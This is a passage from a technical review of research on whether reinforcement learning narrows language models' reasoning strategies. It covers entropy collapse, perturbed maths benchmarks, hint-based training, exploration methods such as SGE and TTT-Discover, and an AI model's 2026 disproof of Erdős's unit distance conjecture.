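The fit is less surprising than it looks, because e^H is close to 1 + H when H is small, so the formula describes little more than performance rising in proportion as entropy falls. The fit also doesn't show that the loss of variety causes the ceiling, since a model that has learned the right answers will naturally be surer of its next token. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some training methods improve performance by deliberately reducing entropy.

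Cui and colleagues' derivation explains why entropy falls so steadily. Entropy falls when tokens that are already probable earn above-average rewards, and rises when improbable tokens do. If a model is choosing between two methods and reward raises the usual one's share from 90% to 95%, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the rarer method succeeds instead and its share rises from 10% to 20%, the entropy rises to 0.50. Most successes on practice problems come from the usual method, so the first change is much more common.

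The researchers also limited updates to the few tokens most responsible for the decline in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's documentation, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. With that version, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8% under GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6%, compared with 38.6%. These results are better evidence than the fitted curve that lost variety holds models back, although the change to the updates may have helped in other ways.

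GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability may cause part of the decline, regardless of which method is better. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this limit reduces entropy even when rewards are random.

### Different words or different steps

Entropy reflects variation in both wording and ideas, so low entropy might only mean that a model has a consistent style. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 20,000 solutions that a range of strong models wrote for 235 AIME questions. They kept solutions with correct answers and used a language model to split them into steps and merge the steps that made the same mathematical point. This gave each question a tree that branches wherever the solutions continue with different steps.

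The researchers then gave each model the start of a solution and measured how strongly it preferred one continuation to another. All four models trained with RLVR had stronger preferences between mathematically different steps than distilled models did, so the narrowing went beyond style. In three of the four, the gap with the distilled models was larger for these choices than for choices between two wordings of the same step.

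Sampling gave a similar result. Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from two distilled models at each of 200 points, before and after RLVR. The average number of different next steps fell by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Gemma-3-12B, and the most common step's share rose by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The changes were modest, and the experiment measured only the next step. Two solutions can differ at one step and still follow the same overall plan, so the results don't show how many strategies the models lost.

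Mazes make the alternatives easier to identify. After supervised fine-tuning on solved mazes, Qwen3-8B solved 8% of 500 test mazes, and RLVR raised this to 13%. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the fine-tuned model solved 63% and the RLVR model 39%. Apparently the fine-tuned model had been trying a wider range of routes but failing because it moved into walls, while RLVR had taught the model to avoid walls but also to favour fewer routes.

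RLVR made the models better at abandoning a bad route. At dead ends, Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15%. The RLVR models also recovered better when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematics solution. A model can therefore become better at recovering from a failed path while it explores fewer alternatives.

Ordinary sampling may also miss methods that a model can use. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) studied tasks with several known methods, such as sorting lists and solving linear equations. They found information about the strategy in a base model's internal activity and trained an added control that made the model use the same strategy on different problems.

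### Small changes that defeat the usual method

Researchers can also test for habit by altering a familiar problem so that its usual method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two variants of each of 279 difficult problems from MATH, a benchmark based on American school competitions. The original method still works on the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a different method even though it looks almost the same as the original problem. All 18 models they tested did worse on the hard variants.

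| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive trios, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle of the trio, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

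Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this problem to the original one and answered 1/12, but that accounted for only 30% of its mistakes. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, so it could solve the problem, but not reliably.

The hard variants also need more difficult mathematics, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure habit alone. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors on hard variants where the model had solved an easier version. They estimate that old methods or assumptions caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting the solved original in the prompt helped the larger models with many of the hard variants but misled them on nearly as many others, and most models improved by less than 5 points.

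### Noticing the change and acting on it

To solve an altered problem, a model has to take in the change, realise that the usual method no longer works, and find one that does. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, isolated the first step by turning well-known puzzles into trivial ones, so finding a new method should not have been the obstacle. In one version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. One reasoning model decided that they must be only temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci solution.

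Many of the models could answer with or without a long chain of thought. Another language model judged whether the beginning of each response showed an understanding of the changed condition.

| Model | Long chain of thought | Understood the change | Correct | Correct when it understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No | 86% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 97% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 89% | 73% | 80% |
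| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 94% | 66% | 69% |

With a long chain of thought, Qwen3-235B understood the changed condition in almost every response but still got most of the puzzles wrong, because it went back to the familiar solution that the condition ruled out. It had a method that could work, since it solved 65% of the puzzles without the long reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect, so long reasoning doesn't always make the habit worse. The study also can't establish whether reinforcement learning caused the effect where it did occur.

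Some models dismissed the changed condition as a typing error, an understandable guess when a user seems to misquote a famous puzzle. But when Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that there were no typing errors, its accuracy on altered AIME problems rose only from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Cutting off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered problems to 51%, but lowered accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

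OMEGA's quintic has the opposite difficulty, since it is easy to see that the practised method has failed but hard to find the substitution. Poor results on altered puzzles and on the quintic may therefore have different causes, and a model that learned to drop failing methods quickly might still be unable to solve the quintic.

More recent models have shown the same habit. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones, and 91% of their errors on the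 altered ones came from looking for a trick. People got 51% of the real riddles and 81% of the altered ones right.

Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model could continue a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But the habit isn't universal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal answer when it should have. All the models answered without extended reasoning and had only one sentence to explain their answers, which gave them little chance to catch the mistake.

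The problem also occurs outside riddles. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the famous answer to the Monty Hall problem, switching doors, in a version where that was wrong. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis no longer fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the familiar diagnosis at a rate of 61%, which was higher than the rate for some less capable models.

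### Practice that rewards more than one method

Reinforcement learning can still leave a model with more than one method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained their mixed model on sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. Forward reasoning became more common, but only in proportion to the problems that suited it. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases, so it still used backward reasoning where that worked better. In the 90% case, a count of methods across all its answers would have suggested a collapse to forward reasoning, even though the model had learned to match methods to problems.

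Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast this with two studies from 2025. In *Echo Chamber*, by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models settle on one output format, which wasn't always the best. In experiments by Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues, models settled on the single most accurate method. The difference may lie in the practice problems, because training favors a single method if it is better on every problem. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise lists the diversity of the training data as one of three influences on how entropy changes.

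The arithmetic problems also made it unusually easy to choose a method. The model is told to find the result in an evaluation problem and x in an inversion problem, so it can identify the right method from the wording alone. In an altered riddle or competition problem, most of the wording suggests the wrong method. Training on pairs of problems that look alike but need different methods might teach models to check whether a method applies, but Fascendini and colleagues leave that test to future work.

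Krishnamurthy and colleagues also did not try practice with no inversion problems, which would be closest to OMEGA's training. The mixed model started with both methods, so if it failed on inversion problems after such practice, the reason could not be that it had never learned a suitable method. If it worked forwards on those problems too, that would be direct evidence that practice with one method had crowded out the other.

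## Training and search methods that reach new strategies

Researchers have tried to help models learn strategies they almost never sample by giving partial credit, supplying the start of a solution, and making the models vary their plans. When one of these methods succeeds, the model may have learned one strategy that its training steered it towards, or it may have become better at finding strategies for new problems. Most of the evidence concerns the first possibility.

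### From no successes to nearly all

The most dramatic result comes from DELTA's factory puzzles. A robot's tape is a row of coloured squares such as RBBR (red, blue, blue, red). A "puller" removes the front square and sends the robot one way or another depending on its colour, and a "painter" adds a square at the end. Sun and colleagues' main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given run of squares, such as BRRR. The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts.

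GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward did not improve the model, because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a dense reward, the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The model passed every test less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply. The trained model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

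The two rewards worked in sequence but neither worked alone, and the arithmetic suggests why. At 768 rollouts per step, even a success rate of one in 10,000 produces a success about every 13 steps, and GRPO gives a lone success a very large weight. Under partial credit, a program that passes 95% of the tests gets nearly the same reward as one that passes them all, so training puts little pressure on the model to fix the last mistake.

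It is less clear that the model found a new strategy. Sun and colleagues published one attempt from before training and one from after, both at writing a program to find the run BRRR on a tape. The untrained model proposed a finite-state machine, a program that keeps track of how much of the run it has matched. But its program stopped at the first wrong letter, so it could find BRRR only at the front of a tape, and it also got the notation wrong. The trained model used the same plan, but its program resumed at the right place after a mismatch. On the tape BBRRR, for example, the second B is not the R that should come next, but it could be the start of BRRR, so the program still counts one letter as matched. One pair of attempts may not be typical, but in this case the untrained model had the right plan and couldn't carry it out, even though it scored zero in 128 attempts.

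Sun and colleagues also tried to replace partial credit with easier puzzles. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, then on HAS. REGEX puzzles involve checking whether a tape fits a pattern, such as one or more copies of RBR followed by an optional B. COMPR puzzles involve reading the tape as a binary number and checking whether it is at least, say, 13. The model mastered HAS after training on REGEX, but stalled at a low success rate after COMPR. So practice with factories in general wasn't enough, and the intermediate puzzles had to resemble HAS. This is evidence against the broader kind of learning, since a model that had got better at finding strategies for factory puzzles should have benefited from either family.

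Partial credit also failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the program has to put a given sequence, such as BR, at the front of the tape. Painters add squares only at the end, so the program has to move the existing squares behind the new ones. If the tape contains only red and blue, one solution is to paint a yellow marker, then B, then R, and keep moving the front square to the end until the marker reaches the front. The tape RB becomes RBYBR, then BYBRR, then YBRRB, and removing the marker leaves BRRB.

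During training on PREPEND, the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity and the difficulty of the family. The partial credit may also have rewarded programs that made no progress towards rotating the tape. For example, a program that just paints BR at the end gives the right result for an empty tape or for BRBR, but does nothing towards the rotation.

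Two attempts to speed up learning on HAS had mixed results. Putting earlier successes back into the training batches made the sudden rise come earlier but slowed the improvement after it. Adding failed test cases to the model's context and letting it try again also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. The model sometimes kept its original program despite this feedback.

### Starting from someone else's first lines

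Partial credit is hard to give in mathematics, but many training problems come with a human solution, and part of it can serve as a hint. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the useful step is to write

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56.

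So b + 7 must divide 56. It is also greater than 16, so it must be 28 or 56. That makes b either 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. A model given the rewritten expression as a hint has only routine work left.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, measured how much such hints help. They collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, they cut the human solution at several points and kept the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then ran GRPO on an equal mix of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems, training the model only to continue from the hint, not to reproduce it.

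The table gives accuracy without hints. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics contest, and the researchers supplied no hints for the problems of either.

| Training | Hard training problems, one attempt | Hard training problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on whole human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
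| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| GRPO with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| GRPO, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO with hints and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The first row shows that these problems were not entirely out of reach. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time fails 128 attempts in a row about half the time, so plain GRPO had rare successes to learn from and used them well. Hints added about 10 points at 16 attempts.

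Hints mattered much more when the training set also included easy problems, as most real training sets would. Without hints, adding the easy problems cut accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues explain this as interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of the rest. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the model learned the hard problem more slowly when the easy one was unrelated. This fits the COMPR result and suggests that not every easier problem prepares a model for a harder one.

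They also tried the obvious ways of making a model explore more. Rewarding entropy, or loosening GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, made the output increasingly random, but the model did not solve appreciably more problems. Varying its tokens more evidently did not lead it to the strategies it needed. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded made results worse.

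Why should practice with a hint help when the hint is gone? *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound. Let p_h be the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it. For each correct hinted solution, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the hint made it, and call the average ρ. Then

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

If the model succeeds half the time with the hint and ρ is 0.7, it must succeed at least 25% of the time without it. If ρ is 7, that guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.05%. A hint that gives away most of the solution makes success easy, but the model may almost never write the resulting solutions without the hint. In that case, reinforcing them does little to help it solve the original problem.

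Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more of the hinted problems but did worse on the unhinted ones. They think a model normally goes back over the hint in its own words, and so practises steps it could later use when starting without a hint.

On the hard problems, then, the model learned solutions that a human opening had steered it towards. The evidence for any broader improvement is the modest gain in contest scores. Hints added 3.5 points on AIME and 6.8 on HMMT when training used only hard problems, and 0.1 and 3.4 points when it included the easy ones. The method also requires training problems that someone has already solved. It is still practical at a large scale, since *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large model with partial hints that shrink as its performance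 improves.

### A curriculum that moves with the model

Cai and colleagues combined a little outside help with a changing set of practice problems. Their method has three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. The two hardest groups are those that took 33 to 256 attempts and those that the model never solved.
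2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups. Its instructions ask it to check its work halfway through and to consider at least one other approach. The student model trains on these solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The student then trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but still to produce some successes.

The next round starts by measuring the improved model again, so the practice problems get harder as it improves.

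The researchers applied this curriculum to five models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared each with its base model and with a copy trained by plain GRPO. Averaged over the models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500), pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with plain GRPO. Counting each model's result on each problem separately, the base models left 538 cases unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, which is a large net gain by the practical test of expansion.

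The gain may be smaller than it appears. The published percentages imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 53 problems unsolved before training, but the count is 86. Some starting scores are also strangely low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, while the smaller Qwen3 model in Qu and colleagues' study solved 48% in a single attempt. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have held the larger model back. If so, part of its improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit. Plain GRPO also did better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

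The test problems were not in the training set, so these results are more direct evidence about the second kind of learning than DELTA's are. Training on solutions from a teacher that always considers another approach might well instill a habit that helps with unfamiliar problems. But Cai and colleagues report no run using the teacher's solutions without the curriculum. They also did not examine which methods the trained models used, so the models could equally have solved the additional problems by using methods they already had more reliably.

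### Varying the plan before the action

Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE) needs no teacher or reference solution. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a method for agents, which are models that act in steps in an environment and see the result of each step. Before every action, the model writes a short description of what it will try next. SGE samples this description at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and everything after it at a lower one. The plans therefore vary a good deal, while the model still carries out each one carefully.

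SGE's other component is reflection. After a failure, SGE sometimes shows the model the failed plan and prompts it to criticise that plan and write a different one. After a success, it sometimes shows the model the successful plan as inspiration. The training algorithm is otherwise GRPO.

One of the tasks is to create a note on a phone with a name ending in ".txt". The app uses ".md" by default, and the model can change this only through a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples from the same screen, the model tapped slightly different spots on the file name. With SGE, it tapped several different parts of the dialogue box, including the menu. Ordinary sampling varied the model's actions but not its strategy, as did the entropy bonuses in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

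Szot and colleagues compared SGE with plain GRPO and other methods meant to encourage exploration in four environments. All the methods prompted the model to plan first, so the comparison with GRPO isolates the effect of SGE's varied sampling and reflection. On 606 hard programming problems used for training, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. With a single attempt, SGE solved 73% and the best of the other methods solved 64%. SGE therefore learned to solve at least two dozen problems that the base model had failed 2,048 times.

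The table gives accuracy on tasks that were not in the training set, with one attempt at each.

| Environment | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Using a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks, in text | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The gains over GRPO are large, and the model did not use reflection during these tests. Of the training methods covered here, SGE has the best evidence that a model became better at working out how to do new tasks on its own.

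SGE's results on new tasks don't yet show that it helps models find new strategies. The new tasks come from the same environments as the old ones, and nobody chose them to make the practised approach fail. A model that learned during training where phone apps put their menus would do better on new phone tasks without being any better at finding strategies. A strategy in SGE is also often only the next step, such as opening a particular menu, rather than an overall plan for the problem. A better experiment would train one model with SGE and another with GRPO on problems that a single method solves, then test both on problems like OMEGA's quintic. Szot and colleagues leave mathematics to future work. They also found that SGE barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which apparently couldn't produce or use varied plans.

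A prompt can ask a model to change its approach without any training. In the transformational mode of *Universe of Thoughts*, a model changes some of a problem's assumptions before solving it. With GPT-4o, this mode got the highest creativity ratings of the matched methods on two design tasks. The tasks were managing traffic on a one-lane bridge (0.68 against 0.65 for the next best, as rated by people) and reducing peak demand for electricity (0.62 against 0.56). With Qwen3-14B, it came sixth of seven on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses. The model often picked a reasonable assumption to change but failed to carry the consequences into its answer. The scores are judgements of novelty and usefulness, so they don't establish that a new approach would work.

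### Searching on a single open problem

The remaining methods focus on a single problem when the model is used. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a store of programs and their scores. It repeatedly puts some earlier programs into a prompt, asks a language model whose parameters never change for an improved version, then runs and scores the result and adds it to the store. This is called evolutionary search because hand-written rules decide which programs to keep, alter and combine.

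TTT-Discover, the method Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also trains the model itself, using reinforcement learning on the problem it is trying to solve. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps at a cost of about $500 per problem.

1. Choose eight earlier solutions from the store as starting points.
2. Have the model write 64 programs from each, 512 in all, to improve the solution or build another.
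3. Run the programs, check that the results are valid and score them.
4. Add the results to the store.
5. Update the model so that its best attempts become more probable.

The choice in the first step balances quality against neglect. Each stored solution s gets the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best result so far from starting at s, P(s) depends on how s ranks in the store, n(s) is the number of times the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c sets the balance. A good solution that the search has rarely built on can therefore beat a slightly better one that it has built on many times.

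The update in the last step also differs from ordinary training, because one excellent solution is worth more here than many good ones. Each attempt with reward R gets a weight proportional to e^(βR), and the average weight is then subtracted. Suppose four attempts score 0.50, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60. Training for the highest average score, with the average reward subtracted, would reinforce the last two in a ratio of about 2 to 3. With the exponential weights and β at 50, the ratio is about 1 to 29, so the best attempt gets nearly all of the reinforcement.

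One of the test problems was Paul Erdős's 1955 minimum overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets A and B of equal size so that, after subtracting each member of B from each member of A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four different differences, so the best count is 1. As n grows, the best count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had shown that it lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

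A step function that describes how densely A fills each part of the range gives an upper bound, which a program can compute directly. Each attempt therefore gets a precise score, and even tiny improvements count. The table gives the best bounds for this problem and for a second one, in which the goal is to find a probability distribution on an interval of length ½ that minimizes the peak density of the sum of two independent draws. Lower is better for both.

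| Method | Minimum overlap | Lowest peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, latest version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

On the minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record. TTT-Discover found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, while AlphaEvolve's function is symmetric and has 95. But sampling the unchanged model 25,600 times also beat AlphaEvolve, and achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record. The model could therefore make a good part of the advance before it was trained on the problem.

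The second problem is better evidence that the search reached a different strategy. The early programs used gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting numbers step by step, and brought the bound down to about 1.510. Later programs mostly used linear programming, following an idea from an earlier human paper, and reached about 1.504. The last gains came from concentrating on the few constraints that were close to their limits. The separate attempts ended at 1.51004, about where gradient descent had stopped helping. That comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed, because the separate attempts lacked both the training and the ability to build on earlier solutions. An open-source version of AlphaEvolve, which can build on earlier solutions, reached 1.50719 with the same model, but many of its attempts ran out of room before they finished.

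TTT-Discover did not steer the model towards a known answer, as hints do, because no one had these record solutions beforehand. Its programs mostly used familiar methods, well chosen and well combined. The same was true of the fast code it wrote for graphics processors. Its best program ran about twice as fast as the top human entry on one type of chip, and the competition's organisers judged its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed.

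Yuksekgonul and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model also became better at finding strategies elsewhere. They count a run as a success if it produces one record solution, however badly the trained model might do on anything else. Their method also relies on a score that can rise a little at a time, such as a bound that can improve in the sixth decimal place. A checker that only accepts or rejects a finished proof doesn't provide such a score.

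## Recombination and invention in the AI mathematics of 2026

TTT-Discover set its records on problems where a score could rise gradually. In 2026, much larger models solved famous open problems that had no such score. In the best-documented case, in May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The model can't have remembered a disproof, because nobody had found one, and its argument succeeds where the standard approach fails. This refutes any claim that language models cannot produce new strategies. It is harder to say whether the model did more than combine known ideas, and the answer depends on the mathematics.

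### Counting unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, in a large grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edges is √65 from 16 others, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Dividing all the coordinates by √65 then gives about 8n pairs one unit apart.

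The number of directions depends on the prime factors of the squared distance. Here they are 5 and 13, both one more than a multiple of 4. A product of t different primes of this kind gives 4 · 2ᵗ directions, so each extra prime doubles the number of directions but also increases the distance, which requires a bigger grid.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, gives a rough calculation that shows how these effects balance. Suppose the t primes are all of about size T. The squared distance is then about Tᵗ, and the grid needs about that many points, so n ≈ Tᵗ. Each point has about 2ᵗ partners, and 2ᵗ is the same as n^(log 2 / log T). The number of pairs is therefore about

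n^(1 + log 2 / log T).

The extra exponent is 0.10 when T is 1,000 and 0.05 when T is a million. A larger n requires more primes, and the small ones soon run out, so T grows and the extra exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent must shrink to zero for every arrangement of points. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), which allows an extra exponent of up to 1/3, so his conjecture could have been false.

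### From the grid to number fields

To see where the doubling comes from, treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are the Gaussian integers, and in them 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives products such as

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

which both lie at distance √65 from zero. There are four ways to choose the factors, and multiplying each product by 1, i, −1 or −i gives all 16 directions.

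A number field is a larger system of the same kind. Adding √3, for example, gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, with four coordinates instead of two. The number of coordinates is the field's degree, D. In suitable fields, a prime can split into as many as D factors, which form D/2 pairs, so t primes offer 2^(Dt/2) choices. But the extra coordinates also raise the number of points, n, to about T^(Dt/2). The factor D/2 appears in both exponents and cancels, so the number of pairs is still n^(1 + log 2 / log T).

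This cancellation may have kept people from finding the disproof. In the companion paper *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Will Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field and let the distance grow. Every field then gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters and no reason to try a sequence of fields.

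The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow, so extra coordinates make n larger. T stays the same, the extra exponent stops shrinking, and the number of pairs is at least n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ > 0.

Factorisation is usually not unique in such fields, so only some of the choices produce usable numbers, and a quantity called the discriminant can make those numbers too sparse. The proof needs fields of arbitrarily high degree in which both losses stay limited and the chosen primes still split. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to obtain fields whose discriminants don't grow too fast, by building an infinite tower of fields, each containing the last. Each number in these fields has D/2 complex versions. To return to the plane, the proof keeps the numbers whose versions are all small and plots one version of each.

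The original proof gave no value for δ. The simplified proof in the companion paper gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by July the best value was about 0.036.

### Old tools in a new place

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists had used the same kind of counting argument to get around the failure of unique factorisation, although they needed only one special number and the new proof needs many. Others had built towers in which infinitely many chosen primes split. Coding theorists and sphere-packing researchers had used lattices from such towers for years.

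Those earlier applications involve high-dimensional spaces, where a field of high degree is natural to try, but the unit distance problem is set in the plane. Alon and colleagues say that the growing degree is a new ingredient in the argument, and that suitable numbers had been counted within a fixed field before.

A formal check supports this division between old and new. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated the proof into 14,831 lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The translation assumes only two earlier results without proving them, both from the theory of towers.

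The model was general-purpose. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had no special training for mathematics and no surrounding software to search through proof strategies. OpenAI also published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary goes through many constructions that fail, including high-dimensional cubes, roots of unity and patterns borrowed from finite arithmetic, and gives reasons for dropping each. It then observes that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree. It suggests that the high degree might be a source of counterexamples rather than a nuisance, and turns to number fields.

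The summary is a good example of how failed attempts can lead a model to an idea that was unlikely at the start. But it is a rewritten account, so it can't show exactly how much the model tried or in what order.

### How original was the idea?

The nine mathematicians disagree about this, or at least stress different things. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, became less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he learned that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know the theory of towers, which is an unlikely combination.

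Jacob Tsimerman came close. He had looked for a counterexample using many different fields, but kept their degree bounded. Letting the degree grow did occur to him, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" with too many ways to set up the construction. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. (According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.)

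Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had looked for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Daniel Litt similarly suggests that problems like this stay open because specialists settle on a wrong belief about the answer or because the solution needs tools from a field they don't know. If they are right, much of the model's advantage came from broad knowledge and persistent search.

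Tim Gowers proposes a way to measure how far away an idea is. Imagine a book of hints in which common hints have short codes, and ask how many bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. A solver without hints could try every code of length k, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time it takes to complete the proof with the right hints. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The last hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but might not be enough. Gowers guesses that the full list would still be fairly short. He suspects that the proof of another of Erdős's conjectures, about the number of different distances among n points, would need a much longer one, because Larry Guth and Nets Katz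 had to bring in several surprising ideas.

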